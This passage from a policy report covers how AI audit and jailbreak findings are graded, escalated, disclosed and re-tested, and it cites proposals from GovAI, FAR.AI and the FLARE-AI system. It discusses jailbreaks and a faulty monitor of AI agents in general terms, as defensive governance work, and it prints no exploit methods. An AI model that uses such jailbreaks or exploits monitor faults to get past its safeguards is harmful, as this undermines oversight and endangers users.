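Some developers may agree to an audit only if they can block publication of the findings. GovAI discusses an "exit clause" that lets them do this but still requires disclosure of the audit's purpose and dates. The developer's engineers could then repair faults the audit uncovered, but the public would not hear about them.

However, letting companies block audit reports also distorts the public record. Suppose ten companies accept audits on these terms, the auditors find serious faults at four, and three of those four block their reports. Someone who relied on the seven published reports would think that one company in seven had serious faults, when the true figure is four in ten.

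The required notice limits the damage, because readers learn from it that three reports are missing. They may guess why, but they can't be sure, since a company could have blocked a report to protect a trade secret.

If a first trial can't go ahead without an exit clause, and the developer uses that clause to block the report, the notice should state that the developer blocked it, and the developer should not be allowed to mention the audit in its publicity. The contract should also let the auditor report a dangerous finding to the board or a regulator.

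### Disagreements about severity

Developers and auditors may agree that a fault exists but disagree about how serious it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) against standards that the people who submit them often can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, choose their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

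This account comes from people who report faults, and a developer might reply that finders exaggerate their discoveries. Both sides have an interest in the grade, so neither should make the final decision on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading standards and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to report such cases in published statistics. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has already published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

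*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the hacker conference DEF CON in which an independent panel settled disputes. Participants received a document stating what a model was for and which faults counted, and they had to support their reports with statistics. Hundreds of people took part, so the procedure can work on a fairly large scale, although a conference exercise puts much less money at stake than a product launch.

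A contract for an ordinary audit could name a similar panel, or one expert whom both sides trust. If the dispute remains unresolved, the report should include both opinions and the evidence for each.

### The escalation ladder

A developer may accept a finding and still do nothing because the repair is expensive. In the example of the faulty monitor, the company might have to shut down most of its AI agents for a month. The team that runs the monitor can't make that decision, so the auditor needs a way to reach someone who can.

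METR's public report on its first visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure for reporting findings, settling disputes or repairing faults. Anthropic fixed the monitoring bug quickly, but that doesn't show how it would have handled a finding that threatened a launch.

GovAI recommends reporting findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person has to review the findings and oversee the response, which makes it harder for the team at fault to handle a problem informally. But the employee may want to play down bad news or lack the authority to impose a costly repair.

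If the employee's response is inadequate, the finding goes to the board or another oversight body. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can help only if it is independent of management and can compel action. The developer and auditor also need to define which findings are serious enough to reach it, and managers may argue that a particular finding does not qualify.

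The last resort is a government body, which would receive a largely unredacted report and might be able to investigate or order repairs. The threat of referral could discourage companies from volunteering for an audit, so GovAI thinks this step may be difficult to arrange while embedded assessments remain voluntary. The agency also needs legal powers that cover the problem and experts who can understand the report.

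Deadlines would make escalation more reliable. For instance, the contract could give a senior employee ten days to produce a repair plan and send the finding to the board automatically if no plan arrives, so nobody would have to argue that the matter was serious enough. The auditor also needs a way to learn whether the company carried out the plan, and otherwise may not find out until the next visit.

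Individual evaluators may need to bypass the usual escalation steps. GovAI wants them to be able to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. An employer might retaliate because it could lose access to the developer's systems, and perhaps income, if one of its staff goes to a regulator.

### Reporting a fault without a contract

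An outsider without a contract can't use this ladder and may struggle even to find out where to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies usually covered model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it (90%), but rarely covered jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model (17%). Companies therefore seem more willing to hear about flaws that threaten their own property and data than about harm to users and the public.

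A developer that provides an address for reporting faults may not give a substantive response. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, through its address for such reports. He received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they first require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing flaws without its consent, even after the flaws are repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit a report without signing such an agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

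Software companies have for decades handled reports of security flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. This procedure combines private notice and delayed publication, both of which *Gender Shades* borrowed, with a neutral coordinator who can alert every affected company. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting it to cover more than security bugs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) developed the idea further, calling for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a way to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

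A standard report has to give the developer enough information to reproduce the fault. This means more than the model's name, because the same model may behave differently in a chatbot, in another company's product or under different settings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could get reports to the right people. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

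### What has changed since 2025

Longpre and several co-authors from the 2025 paper have since built such a system with other researchers. Only three of the 12 existing reporting systems they compared allowed anonymous reports. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form run by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues security flaws. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

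The flaw-reporting system FLARE-AI has six required questions and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the system directs those reporters to the authorities and doesn't accept the file. For other flaws, it produces a report that both people and computers can read. The reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases.

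The designers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the version they released on July 1, 2026 was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). One of these is Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software repairs since 1988. The university says the centre's experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted.

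The 2025 proposal has led to a working form and at least one experienced coordinator, but developers have not committed to repairing what people report. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who reported real flaws and pointed out confusing questions. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system covers only general-purpose AI, so someone who finds a fault in a bank's loan-scoring system still has to approach the bank or its regulator.

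### How long to wait before publishing

In software security, people who found a flaw traditionally waited a few months before publishing it and could warn other affected companies privately in the meantime. This deadline keeps a company from postponing a repair indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up software repairs, although nobody has shown the same for AI.

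How long an auditor should wait before publishing depends on whether publication would help someone cause harm. If a hiring tool marks down applicants who stammer, publishing the finding would give attackers nothing to use and would let applicants ask for a different kind of interview. The auditor needs to wait only for the factual check, perhaps 30 days. But anyone who reads about a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot could try it, so the auditor might wait up to 90 days for a repair and withhold the exact method for longer.

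These figures are only suggestions. GovAI proposes that evaluators recommend a repair period but doesn't specify its length, and AI faults vary a great deal. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If a repair does take a year, the auditor can disclose that the weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

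When several companies have the same flaw, they should all receive notice on the same day, with one publication date. If one company repairs the flaw in ten days and another needs sixty, an auditor who publishes the method on day 11 exposes the second company's users. A company that wants an extension should have to show what it has done so far. The auditor should publish early if criminals are already using the flaw, since secrecy then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

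### Signs that an audit changed nothing

One bad sign is that the developer publishes no response, or one that only thanks the auditor and promises to take the findings seriously. GovAI recommends that developers state which recommendations they will adopt, how and by when, and explain why they are declining the others. They should then report on their progress. A refusal with reasons is more useful than a vague promise, because other experts can examine the reasons.

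Developers may also promise a repair without setting a deadline, and "we are working on this" can remain true for years. A date gives the auditor, customers and journalists a reason to ask again, especially if the developer also names the person responsible.

A developer may announce a repair that nobody outside the company has tested. A re-test should use new examples as well as the old ones. SecureBio, for instance, keeps some test questions entirely private and compares how a model performs on them with how it performs on the others. It also gives developers only overall scores, so they can't pick out individual questions and train for them.

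A re-test also needs enough attempts. AI models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a fault may appear only occasionally. Suppose a chatbot originally gave a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts. If the developer repaired nothing, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 50 new attempts would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such re-tests would therefore make an unrepaired chatbot look fixed. The auditor would need 149 attempts without a dangerous answer to bring that chance below 5%, assuming the attempts are independent. Anyone with access to the product can run such a test, even if the developer has published nothing. But companies often update products without telling users, so the auditor should save the original prompts, answers, dates and settings before reporting the fault.
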